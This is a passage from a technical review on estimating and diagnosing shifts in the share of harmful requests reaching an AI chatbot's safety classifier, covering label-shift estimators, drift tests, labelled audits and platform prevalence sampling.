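Wu and Resnick then estimated how common toxic comments were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. They gathered comments on about 15,600 news stories and took equal numbers from each platform for each story, so that a contentious story would not count more on one platform than another. Jigsaw's Perspective API scored the comments. For calibration, crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, with five workers labelling each comment. The other comments had no labels.

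The team's headline averages are 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. The choice of assumption changed these estimates much more than chance error, which was small. Histogram matching gave more extreme results than averaging because it amplifies any movement in the scores. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit according to averaging, which assumes that the calibration curve stays fixed, but less toxic according to histogram matching, which assumes that the scores within each class do.

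In May 2022, Wu and Resnick also found that the Perspective API had begun to return much lower scores for many comments. They scored the labelled comments from 2021 with both the old and new versions and fitted a calibration curve to each. After the change, the histogram matching estimate and the average raw score both fell sharply. The average of the calibrated scores barely changed, rising slightly for Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly for Twitter.

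Wu and Resnick think it unlikely that toxicity changed so abruptly, and they count this steadiness as one reason to prefer the fixed-curve assumption for toxicity. The argument is reasonable but limited, because an average through an old curve moves less than the true rate whenever the base rate changes, as in Change A. The average would therefore tend to look steady whether or not toxicity had changed.

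### False-positive rates on real users

Adjusted counting needs the false-positive rate on live traffic, but operators often measure it on curated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the two rates can be very different, and not only for MTK on Llama-2. They tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models, with a 5% budget set on 200 Dolly prompts.

MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. Three of the other four detectors exceeded the 5% budget on all four models, and the remaining one exceeded it on three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the budget.

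With only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the real rate up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. Small samples do not explain the gap, because thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat held up better. A few obvious attacks among the supposedly benign prompts do not explain it either, because removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts carried over to the other better than thresholds from Dolly did, though still imperfectly.

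A base-rate estimate that uses the false-positive rate from curated data would be far too high. On the Llama-2 model, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks at the Dolly threshold and flagged 23.6% of benign ToxicChat prompts. An operator who assumed the curated false-positive rate of 5% but received only benign traffic like ToxicChat's would calculate (23.6% − 5%) ÷ (96.5% − 5%) and conclude that about 20% of requests were attacks.

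If the gap between curated and real prompts is constant, it nearly cancels when the operator compares two days, as does chance error in the reference data. But an event like Change B widens the gap overnight, so the comparison shows a rise in estimated harm.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brings the false-positive rate back to about 5% but lowers MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. The operator has to measure both rates again at the new threshold before estimating anything.

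### Harm that the reference data do not contain

Suppose criminals invent a fraud around a payment service that launched last month, and 3,000 requests a day ask the chatbot for help with it. The base rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. Adjusted counting estimates 0.88% if the classifier flags all of the new requests, and 0.50%, the same as on an ordinary day, if it flags none. The estimate is right only if the classifier catches about 80% of the new fraud, the same share it catches of the older kinds of harm.

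Lecestre's guarantee for the maximum-likelihood estimate covers traffic of this kind, but only for the class shares among familiar requests. The proof treats unfamiliar requests as contamination from an unknown source. Among the 997,000 familiar requests, 0.50% are harmful, so an estimate of 0.50% counts as a success. This is useful when the unfamiliar requests are noise, but if they are a new form of attack, a robust estimator leaves those attacks out of its estimate. Lecestre cites earlier work that also estimates the unfamiliar share, but that work's guarantee holds for only one type of contamination.

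### When the assumption nearly holds

Prior shift rarely holds exactly, so an operator needs to know how much a small violation affects the estimates. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson et al., 2023) defines **relaxed label shift**, in which the class shares may change by any amount but the distribution of inputs within each class may move by no more than a small distance ε. The paper motivates this definition with the COVID-19 epidemic, in which the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself.

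Their benchmark covers 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including one of toxic comments. The datasets have natural differences within each class, such as photographs from different sources, and the team also varied the class shares. It then trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled new data. When the class shares changed severely, these methods often did worse than a classifier that ignored the new data.

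Two additions repaired much of this. One balances the classes during training, and the other reweights the final probabilities by an estimate of the new class shares, much as the odds formula does. Together, they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class shares changed greatly and altered it by less than half a point when the shares did not change. An estimated class share can therefore help even when the assumption behind it holds only roughly. However, these results measure overall accuracy, which barely reflects performance on a class that makes up 0.5% of traffic.

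Wu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, tested estimators under mild violations of the assumption by blurring and brightening 30% or 50% of the test images at random. A maximum-likelihood estimator whose classifier they had trained to be less overconfident had smaller errors than the standard version. They add that how well this setting matches real data needs further study. This doubt is serious for safety classifiers because random blur, unlike the television thriller in Change B, does not make benign items look harmful.

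*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019), which introduced the regularised confusion-matrix method, adds a term to its error bound for slight departures from prior shift. More data cannot shrink this term, because it measures a real difference between the old and new populations.

Lecestre's bound for maximum likelihood has a similar term, the squared Hellinger distance between the old and new distributions within a class. In Change B, this squared distance is 0.0008 for the benign scores across the three bands. If the unknown constant in the bound were 1, the bound on the base-rate error would be about 1.4 percentage points, close to the actual error of 1 point. A shift affecting 1% of benign requests is enough to triple the estimate.

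An operator would therefore need to know that ε is tiny, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that such small distances are hard to verify from finite samples. In Change B the samples would also need labels.

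## Diagnosing the shift from unlabelled traffic

A label-shift estimator returns a base rate whether or not prior shift has occurred, so an operator needs separate evidence about the kind of shift. The operator already has live text and scores, and can use them to detect whether traffic has changed at all and to identify which distribution changed. Identification is much harder than detection.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) describes tests for a change in each of five distributions: the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). The tests use labels from both the old and new data. Without live labels, an operator can test only P(x) directly and has to infer the rest.

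### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the reference scores with the live scores. At every possible threshold, it computes the share of each set that falls below the threshold. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the two distributions differ.

In Change A, the share of requests below the blocking threshold falls from 98.605% to 97.815%, a gap of 0.79 percentage points. Against a very large stored reference, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 ÷ √n, where n is the number of live scores. The 0.79-point gap becomes significant after about 30,000 requests, or about 45 minutes of traffic. The stored scores need no labels, so the operator can use a whole ordinary day of traffic as the reference.

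Change B produces the same scores, so it produces the same gap. In Change C the gap is 0.005 points, and the test would need about 740 million requests, or two years of traffic, to detect it.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this test detects prior shift whenever adjusted counting works, because under prior shift the distribution of a classifier's outputs changes if and only if the base rate does. They tried it on handwritten digits after removing some of the fives from the reference data, and it detected the change more often than a test on the images themselves and nearly as often as a test on the true labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that comparing a trained classifier's outputs was also the best detection method across a wider range of changes, including changes to the inputs.

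But matching scores do not prove that nothing has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers automated risk decisions such as fraud checks, calls a stable score distribution "necessary but not sufficient for reliability". A fraudster can keep scores ordinary while the boundary between fraud and honest payments moves. The rewritten policy clause in the earlier example has the same effect without an adversary.

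### Comparing content

Scores discard most of what a text contains, so the other common detector compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents each text. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a pair of embeddings a similarity near 1 when they are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², is then:

MMD² = average similarity of two reference texts + average similarity of two live texts − 2 × average similarity of a reference text and a live text

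If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel except for random variation. To estimate the size of that variation, the operator pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD² is at least as large as that of the original two sets.

With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so it can detect a change that leaves the scores the same. It is poor at detecting changes that affect a small share of traffic. If a fraction ε of requests is replaced with a new kind of request, MMD² equals ε² times the MMD² between the old traffic and the new kind. In Changes A and B, ε is 1%, so MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the traffic had changed.

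### Detection on safety classifiers

Leong tested both detectors on four text safety classifiers. Each of 800 runs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used a stream of 500 benign prompts followed by 300 altered ones. The altered prompts included paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages within long texts, real jailbreaks, and prompts with adversarial suffixes. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the alarm threshold using streams without a change.

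A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream caused no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. All 800 altered streams eventually caused an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. The alarm came before the change in 68 runs and on the unchanged stream in 45, and both happened in 7. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 requests. The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. On the Singlish prompts, the alarm took 94 requests with Llama Guard 3's scores and 32 with those of DeBERTa, a much smaller model.

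Varied benign traffic also causes false alarms. Leong assembled harmless prompts from general chat, code, creative writing and long conversations, then scored them with DeBERTa. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the same mixture brought it down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate the alarm on real traffic that includes ordinary day-to-day variation.

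These results concern only detection. Leong acknowledges that the base rate and the wording change together in this benchmark, so either could have caused a correct alarm. The long-text runs show this ambiguity. The test software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless surrounding text in 200 of the 300 prompts, but every stream in those runs still caused an alarm.

The changes were also far larger than those in the running example. When Leong simulated altered prompts as a constant share of traffic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 80% of cases only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate small deviations over time, needed a share of 4% and took about 930 requests. Changes A and B alter 1% of traffic, which a window of 100 scores has almost no chance of revealing, though a busy chatbot can use a window hundreds of times longer. Accumulating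 methods may be less dependable on varied traffic, since CUSUM's false-alarm rate reached 100% in one of Leong's runs and barely changed in another of the same design.

MMD on the classifiers' embeddings raised an alarm in all 120 runs in which Leong tested it, as soon as it had a full window of altered prompts. Its false-alarm rate ranged from zero for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard 3. These results again show that MMD is sensitive to a very large change, but an alarm does not identify the kind of change.

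### Checking whether any mixture fits

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) formally defines prior shift as a change in which the old and new inputs are both mixtures of the same class distributions. Unlabelled scores are therefore enough to test for it. If no mixture of the two reference histograms fits the live one to within chance error, something other than the base rate has changed.

With k score bands, the histogram has k − 1 free shares. Estimating the base rate uses one of them, which leaves k − 2 to check against the prediction. A plain flag has only two bands, so no shares are left to check, and some base rate can nearly always explain the flagged share. The exception is a flagged share outside the range between the two error rates, as happened with Wu and Resnick's weak classifier, whose estimate was 98%.

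The three bands in the running example allow one check, which the operator can make by applying adjusted counting at both the blocking threshold and the stricter threshold at the bottom of the high band. The stricter threshold flags 30% of harmful requests and 0.1% of benign ones.

Suppose a chemical spill makes the news, and questions about it replace 10,000 of the day's ordinary benign requests. The classifier puts 8,000 of them in the middle band, 2,000 in the low band and none in the high band. The dashboard shows 21,850 flags, as in Changes A and B.

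| | Share above blocking threshold | Base-rate estimate | Share above strict threshold | Base-rate estimate | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1.395% | 0.50% | 0.250% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| Change A | 2.185% | 1.50% | 0.549% | 1.50% | 1.5% |
| Change B | 2.185% | 1.50% | 0.549% | 1.50% | 0.5% |
| News of a spill | 2.185% | 1.50% | 0.249% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| Change C | 1.390% | 0.49% | 0.249% | 0.50% | 1% |

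For the spill, the two thresholds give estimates of 1.5% and 0.5%, which cannot both be right. With 10,000 benign reference requests, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.14 points from chance error in the benign histogram. The one-point gap is seven times that, so the operator can reject prior shift. The check does not show which estimate is right, or whether either is. Here the stricter threshold happens to give the correct estimate because the new questions never reach the high band.

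Wu and Resnick describe *median sweep*, which estimates prevalence by applying adjusted counting at many thresholds and taking the median. They note that it has worked well on some datasets but lacks a theoretical justification. For diagnosing the shift, the spread of the estimates is more useful than their median, which can hide disagreement among them.

Some spread comes from chance, especially at thresholds where the true-positive and false-positive rates are close, because the formula divides by their difference. According to *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023), median sweep drops any threshold where the difference is below one quarter. The difference at the strict threshold here is 0.299, so median sweep would narrowly keep it.

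A formal version compares all the bands at once. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) uses a similar test outside machine learning. To decide whether a company moved gradually from one procedure to another, it tests whether the histogram of cases in the transition period is a mixture of the histograms before and after. It searches over the mixing weights with a chi-square test of fit and rules out a gradual change if no weights pass.

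Used unchanged on a safety classifier, this test can wrongly reject prior shift because it treats the component histograms as exact, while the operator has estimated them from a limited reference set. Suppose 13 of the 10,000 benign reference requests fall in the high band by chance, instead of the expected 10. On a normal day with a million requests, the best-fitting mixture would then have a chi-square value of about 13, against a cutoff of 3.84, so the operator would reject prior shift even though nothing had changed.

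The operator can get round this in two ways. One is to resample the reference set many times to learn how much misfit its own errors produce, and set the cutoff accordingly. The other is to compare live traffic with the live traffic of an ordinary day. Under prior shift, the two days contain the same components, so any extra flags must split between the bands in a fixed ratio, with 62% in the middle band and 38% in the high band. The 7,900 extra flags in Change A fit this ratio, with 4,910 in the middle band and 2,990 in the high band. The flags after the spill do not fit it, since the middle band gains 7,910 and the high band loses 10.

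Lipton and colleagues propose the same kind of check using richer features than scores. The operator weights the labelled reference items to match the estimated class shares, then uses a kernel to measure the distance between the weighted set and live traffic. If prior shift is a good approximation, the remaining distance should be about what chance alone would produce.

A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because Changes B and C both pass the score check.

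### Testing again after matching the base rate

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, turned this idea into an automatic diagnosis. Their method has four steps:

1. Run Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs and an MMD test on embeddings, with a correction for running several tests. Stop if no test finds a difference.
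2. Estimate the new base rate with a label-shift estimator.
3. Resample the labelled reference set so that its base rate matches the estimate.
4. Run both tests again on the resampled set and read off the diagnosis.

| Do embeddings still differ after resampling? | Did outputs differ before resampling and match after it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Prior shift |
| Yes | Yes | Prior and covariate shift together |
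| Yes | No | Covariate shift alone |

The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created prior shift by changing the share of each label, and covariate shift by changing the share of women or the mix of scanners and data sources. They drew 200 random test sets for each setting. The reference sets for chest X-rays contained 2,000 images.

With 500 test images, the method correctly identified prior shift in 85% of cases and changes of scanner or data source in 89% of cases on average. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified prior shift in 95% of cases, but cases that mixed both kinds of shift were harder, with an average of 85% correct. Results for these mixed cases ranged from 75% for changes of sex and disease rate in one X-ray collection to 100% for the retinal images.

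Tests on outputs and tests on embeddings were both necessary. Output tests were best at detecting prior shift, while embedding tests found fewer than half the cases on average. But output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of X-rays that came from women.

The paper defines label shift incorrectly, which could mislead a reader who wants to copy the method. Its definition holds P(Y|X) fixed, which is the condition for covariate shift. The experiments do test prior shift as defined here, because they resample images by label and so keep P(X|Y) fixed. The paper also prints the ratio of class shares inverted before using it correctly.

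Results will probably be worse on a safety classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues tested only images, and Leong's benchmark, which does use text, tests whether methods detect a shift but not whether they identify its type. A set of 1,000 requests at a base rate of 0.5% contains only about five harmful ones. Most importantly, a change of scanner or patient sex often has little effect on the classifier's outputs, which helps the method separate the causes. But the thriller in Change B raises scores in the same way new harmful requests would.

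In Change A of the running example, the estimate of 1.5% is right, the resampled reference set matches live traffic, and the decision table correctly diagnoses prior shift. In Change B, the estimate is again 1.5%, although the base rate has not moved. The outputs differ before resampling and match afterwards, which the table treats as evidence of prior shift. If the embeddings reveal the thriller questions, the embeddings still differ after resampling, so the table diagnoses both prior and covariate shift. If the embeddings miss those questions, it diagnoses only prior shift. Both diagnoses are wrong, because Change B is covariate shift alone.

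In Change C, the outputs hardly differ at any stage. If the new phrasings are detectable in the embeddings, the method diagnoses covariate shift alone. That label fits when any reader can recognise the meaning despite the wording, but the method still estimates the base rate at about 0.49% even though it has doubled.

### Why scores cannot separate Changes A and B

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that a change in image characteristics can affect outputs much as a change in disease prevalence does. A short proof from three premises shows that no statistical improvement can remove this problem for Changes A and B.

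The test can be any method that uses only reference data and live scores, without live labels or live text. Examples include a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a histogram fit or a neural network.

**The two changes give every score the same frequency.** Let h(s) be the share of harmful reference requests with score s, and g(s) the share of benign ones. The frequency of s in live traffic is:

Change A: 0.015 × h(s) + 0.985 × g(s)

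Change B: 0.005 × h(s) + 0.010 × h(s) + 0.985 × g(s)

The middle term in Change B is the thriller questions. Adding the first two terms gives the line for Change A.

**Requests arrive independently.** A sample of any size, in any order, then has the same probability under both changes.

The test therefore diagnoses prior shift with the same probability, p, under both changes. It is right about Change A with probability p and about Change B with probability at most 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the two cannot exceed one half. Collecting more traffic or using finer score bands doesn't help.

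The proof also shows where other information could help. An operator who knows that the thriller aired last night has evidence that isn't in the scores. A jump in requests just after the broadcast may be a hint, but organised abuse can also come in bursts.

Reading the live text relaxes the first premise, and it is enough for some changes but not for all. Take the earlier question about which household chemicals one must never mix. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 reference requests ask it, 10 of them from would-be poisoners, and that the other 900 requests are benign. Later, 120 of every 1,000 requests ask the question and 880 are ordinary. Two explanations fit:

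- Under covariate shift, the question is still harmful 10% of the time, so there are 12 harmful requests.
- Under prior shift, there are 32 harmful requests, all of which ask the question. The other 968 are benign, and one in eleven of them asks it, as before, which makes 88. The total is again 120.

Both explanations give every text the same frequency, but their numbers of harmful requests differ by a factor of almost three. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that the same labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs can imply one error rate on the new data under covariate shift and another under prior shift. Every method of estimating accuracy without new labels therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of shift.

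*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about prediction sets, the lists of plausible labels a classifier can return instead of a single label. Without an assumption linking the new labels to the old ones, no method that lacks new labels can guarantee how often these sets include the true label for each class. Assuming either covariate shift or prior shift makes a guarantee possible, given some further conditions. The paper does not claim that these are the only assumptions that would work.

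### When embeddings help

Change B is easier than the question about chemicals, because a reader can tell a question about a television plot from a real request for help. Embeddings help if the new benign requests differ in content from harmful ones and the embedding model represents the difference. If viewers used the same words as poisoners, embeddings would be no more useful than scores.

The two changes are easier to tell apart in the flagged requests than in all traffic, where questions about the thriller make up only 1%. Under Change A, the 21,850 flagged requests would be 55% harmful and 45% benign, and both groups would look as they did in the flagged part of the reference data. Under Change B, thriller questions replace 8,000 of the harmful requests and make up 37% of the queue. Because MMD² grows with the square of the share, testing only flagged requests raises the signal more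 than a thousandfold. The operator can build the comparison set by mixing harmful and benign flagged reference requests in a ratio of 55 to 45. The comparison remains valid under prior shift because each class's flagged requests still look the same.

The choice of embedding also matters. A safety classifier gives the thriller questions the same scores as real requests, so its last layers may represent the two in the same way. In tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, the diagnostic model's own embeddings revealed changes in patient sex less well than embeddings from encoders trained on unlabelled images. With those encoders, detection averaged 85% at 250 images and reached 100% at 1,000. An encoder trained on everyday photographs worked about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better. For text, this suggests using embeddings from a general model instead of the safety classifier's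 own.

Because each layer of a neural network can discard information, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, measured how far an input's activations in an earlier layer were from the average activations for each class. On several image collections, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on these distances detected covariate shift more often than tests on the final outputs, often by a wide margin. They expected no such gain for prior shift, because the outputs already summarise the network's information about the label, and they found none.

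A clear difference in embeddings shows only that the flagged requests include something new. Suppose that, instead of the thriller, a new kind of fraud adds 10,000 requests a day that score like the old harmful ones. The embeddings would again differ from the prediction, but this time the base rate really would be 1.5%. The operator gets a cluster of unfamiliar requests, which a person has to read to judge whether they are harmful.

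### Adding a second classifier

Wu and Resnick suggest a check that needs no embeddings. The operator calibrates two independent classifiers on the same labelled sample and scores the same live traffic with both. The operator then estimates the base rate twice for each classifier, once by assuming that the score distribution within each class is unchanged, as under prior shift, and once by assuming that the old calibration curve still holds and averaging the calibrated scores. The assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree is more plausible.

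Suppose the second classifier catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of ordinary benign ones. It recognises fiction better than the first and flags only 5% of the thriller questions.

| | Change A, first classifier | Change A, second classifier | Change B, first classifier | Change B, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted counting | 1.50% | 1.50% | 1.50% | 0.56% |
| Average through the old curve | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.52% |
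| True base rate | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Under prior shift, every classifier's adjusted count estimates the same base rate at every threshold. In Change B, the two adjusted counts are far apart, which rules out prior shift. The averages are closer together, so the check correctly favours a fixed calibration curve, even though the first classifier's curve has moved.

The check is less useful in Change A because the two classifiers agree under both methods. They separate harmful from benign requests about equally well, so their averages lag behind the true rate by about the same amount. Agreement under averaging is therefore weak evidence for a fixed curve, though disagreement under adjusted counting is strong evidence against prior shift.

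The change to the Perspective API in Wu and Resnick's toxicity study provided a looser form of this check. The old version scored the weeks before the change and the new version scored the weeks after it, so comparing their scores required assuming that toxicity itself held steady. Scoring the same weeks with both versions would have made that assumption unnecessary.

The two classifiers must also make different mistakes. If both had been trained on the same public datasets and both misclassified the thriller questions as real requests, their adjusted counts in Change B would both be 1.5%, and the agreement would make the operator more confident in a wrong estimate.

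## Diagnosing the shift with a small labelled audit

Changes A and B produce identical scores, so only labels or content can tell them apart. The flagged queue is the easiest place to start. If a reviewer labels 20 flagged requests drawn at random, about 11 should be harmful under Change A, where precision is 54.9%, and about 4 under Change B, where it is 18.3%.

If the operator diagnoses Change A when at least eight of the 20 flagged requests are harmful, the diagnosis will be wrong by chance in about 6% of audits under Change A and 2% under Change B. Labelling 40 flagged requests reduces both error rates to about 1% or less. A random sample of all traffic would need about 1,000 labels to do as well as the 20 flagged ones, because even a sample that large would contain only about 15 harmful requests under Change A and 5 under Change B.

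The 20 labels show that false positives have risen, but not why. Questions about the chemical spill in the earlier example would also leave 18.3% of the queue harmful, so the operator has to read the sixteen or so benign requests to learn which topic caused the rise.

Change C leaves precision almost unchanged, so labelling flagged requests would not reveal it, however many were labelled. The extra harmful requests are among the unflagged ones, where a random sample of 1,000 would contain about six harmful requests instead of one. An operator who raises the alarm at four or more harmful requests in that sample would miss Change C about 14% of the time and raise a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. With 2,000 labels and an alarm at six, both error rates would be about 2%.

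These figures take the ordinary rate of one in 1,000 as known. If it came from an earlier audit of the same size, finding six harmful requests now against one then would be weak evidence that the rate had risen. Even if the rate had not changed, six or more of the seven would fall in the later audit one time in sixteen.

### Sampling by score band

An operator who does not know which shift has happened needs labels from both sides of the threshold. A common design is to draw a separate random sample from each score band and heavily oversample the rare high scores. Wu and Resnick recommend sampling by score whenever the classes are unbalanced.

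Suppose the operator labels 2,000 requests from the low band and 200 each from the middle and high bands. In Change A, these samples contain about 6, 92 and 164 harmful requests. That makes 262 of 2,400, or 10.9%, about seven times the true base rate. To remove the bias, the operator weights the harmful share in each band by that band's share of live traffic:

0.978 × 0.307% + 0.0164 × 45.8% + 0.0055 × 82.0% ≈ 1.5%

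Equivalently, the operator can weight each label by the number of live requests it represents, which is 489 in the low band, 82 in the middle band and 27 in the high band. The operator chose the sample sizes and so knows these weights exactly, which means the correction needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

In Change A, the design estimates the base rate with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for 2,400 labels drawn at random. Random sampling would need about 8,100 labels to match it. In Change C, the advantage shrinks to 0.17 points against 0.20, because most harmful items now fall in the low-score band. Sampling by score saves labels only to the extent that the classifier still gives harmful items high scores.

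Wu and Resnick mention Neyman allocation as one way to divide the labels. It gives each band labels in proportion to the band's size times the standard deviation of its labels. With the numbers from Change A, the low band gets 84% of the labels, close to the split above. An operator who uses most of the labels on high scores, where harm is easy to find, will therefore get a worse estimate of the base rate.

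A sample of this kind can also mislead. In the raw audit, 164 of the 262 harmful requests, or 63%, come from the high band, although only 30% of harmful live requests score there. An analyst who compared the 63% with the 30% in the reference data would wrongly conclude that harmful requests now look different, and would reject prior shift even though it holds exactly.

Wu and Resnick warn against estimating class-conditional distributions directly from such a sample. The share of harmful requests within a band is safe to use, because sampling within the band is random. Multiplying each band's share by its number of live requests gives 3,000, 7,500 and 4,500 harmful requests, so the correct distribution across the bands is 20%, 50% and 30%. The low-band figure is the noisiest because it rests on about six harmful labels, each representing 489 requests. The estimated 20% could easily come out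 anywhere from 13% to 26%.

Surfaces with different traffic need separate samples. In Wu and Resnick's toxicity study, a comment with a raw score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter. If an audit pooled the three, a change in the share of comments from each platform could look like a change in harm.

### Comparing the audit with the reference data

Wu and Resnick suggest collecting a second labelled sample from the new data and checking which properties of the old sample still hold. The table makes this comparison for the running example, after reweighting. Each cell lists the low, middle and high bands in that order. The last row adds a case in which the number of middle-band requests doubles, perhaps because a chemistry course has begun, but the share of them that is harmful stays the same.

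| | Share harmful in each band, P(y given score) | Spread of harmful requests, P(score given harmful) | Spread of benign requests, P(score given benign) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0.10%, 21.8%, 60.1% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% | |
| Change A | 0.31%, 45.8%, 82.0% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% | Prior shift |
| Change B | 0.10%, 15.3%, 27.3% | 20%, 50%, 30% | 98.2%, 1.4%, 0.4% | New benign requests that score high |
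| Change C | 0.61%, 21.9%, 60.2% | 60%, 25%, 15% | 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% | Harm that the classifier misses |
| Borderline requests double | 0.10%, 21.8%, 60.1% | 13%, 67%, 20% | 98.1%, 1.8%, 0.1% | Covariate shift that leaves the calibration curve intact |

In Change A, both spreads match the reference, and the odds of harm rise by the same factor, 3.03, in every band. In Change B, the odds fall by a different factor in each band, which a new base rate alone could not cause. Change C differs from the reference only in the low band and in the spread of harmful requests.

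A change in the second column means only that the calibration curve needs replacing. It does not rule out covariate shift, as Change B shows. Someone has to read the requests to learn whether similar texts have changed their meaning.

The earlier case of a new fraud that scores like the old harm would give the same row as Change A, and the odds formula would be right for it too.

The 2,400 labels are enough to tell most of these rows apart. In the high band, 200 labels would contain about 164 harmful requests in Change A and 55 in Change B, compared with 120 under the old curve. The low band is harder because its 2,000 labels would contain only about two harmful requests in Change B, six in Change A and twelve in Change C, and chance can obscure the difference between neighbouring counts.

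### Testing each part of the distribution

An operator who wants a formal test can use DetectShift, the method that *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* introduces. It measures each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new data, the logarithm of how much more frequent each observation is in the new data than in the old. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it splits in two ways:

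KL of (x, y) = KL of x + KL of y given x

KL of (x, y) = KL of y + KL of x given y

Prior shift makes the last term zero, and covariate shift makes the "y given x" term zero. With the three score bands standing in for x, the running example gives these values, in thousandths:

| | Total | Score | Label given score | Label | Score given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 6.53 | 2.29 | 4.24 | 6.53 | 0 |
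| Change B | 3.71 | 2.29 | 1.42 | 0 | 3.71 |
| Change C | 5.76 | 0.00 | 5.76 | 1.94 | 3.82 |

Changes A and B have the same entry in the score column, the only column available without live labels, but differ in the label column. If the full text were used instead of the bands, the "label given" entry for Change B would be zero.

Nobody can tabulate full texts like this, so DetectShift trains a classifier to tell old items from new ones and converts the classifier's probabilities into frequency ratios. It estimates the two conditional terms by subtraction.

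To test whether a term is larger than chance would produce, the method repeatedly shuffles which items count as old and which as new, and recomputes the term each time. For the "x given y" term, it shuffles only among items with the same label. For the "y given x" term, it fits a model of the label given the text, replaces the new items' real labels with random draws from that model, and checks whether the real labels give an unusually large term. The shuffling tests keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level however poor the classifier is. The "y given x" test does so only approximately, and how closely depends on how good the label model is.

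The team first ran the tests on artificial data, with 2,500 training and 2,500 test items. When nothing had changed, the detection rate stayed near the chosen false-alarm rate of 5%, and it approached 100% as the changes grew. With sets of 500 items, DetectShift was about as sensitive as existing tests to changes in the labels or the inputs alone, and significantly more sensitive to both kinds of conditional change.

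DetectShift was tested on Amazon food reviews in which only the mix of star ratings had been changed. With 30,000 reviews, a tenth of them held out for testing, it detected every resulting change and correctly reported no change in the distribution of text given the rating. Older tests missed the change in the distribution of ratings given the text.

Those classes were far more balanced than the classes in safety data. The artificial labels started out half positive, and the review data had roughly equal numbers of each of its five ratings. A random audit of 2,500 requests at a base rate of 0.5% would contain about 12 harmful ones, too few to show whether the wording of harmful requests has changed. Oversampling high scores would find more, but it breaks the tests' assumption that each dataset is a random sample. An operator can correct for this by comparing old and new labels within one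 score band at a time, which tests whether the calibration curve has changed, or by building the sampling weights into the shuffling.

### How platforms measure prevalence

Social platforms run audits of this kind continuously. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's, which defines prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content. Each day the system draws posts with probability proportional to their views times a risk score, and a language model labels them. The estimate divides each label's contribution by the post's chance of selection, as the band weights do.

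Over a year of daily runs, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a prevalence of about 0.5%, adding the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Giving the score too much weight, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times wider because a few posts with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

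An outdated classifier's scores can still be used to choose the audit sample, provided that every item keeps some chance of selection. Outdated scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the score in the simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval widened by 63%.

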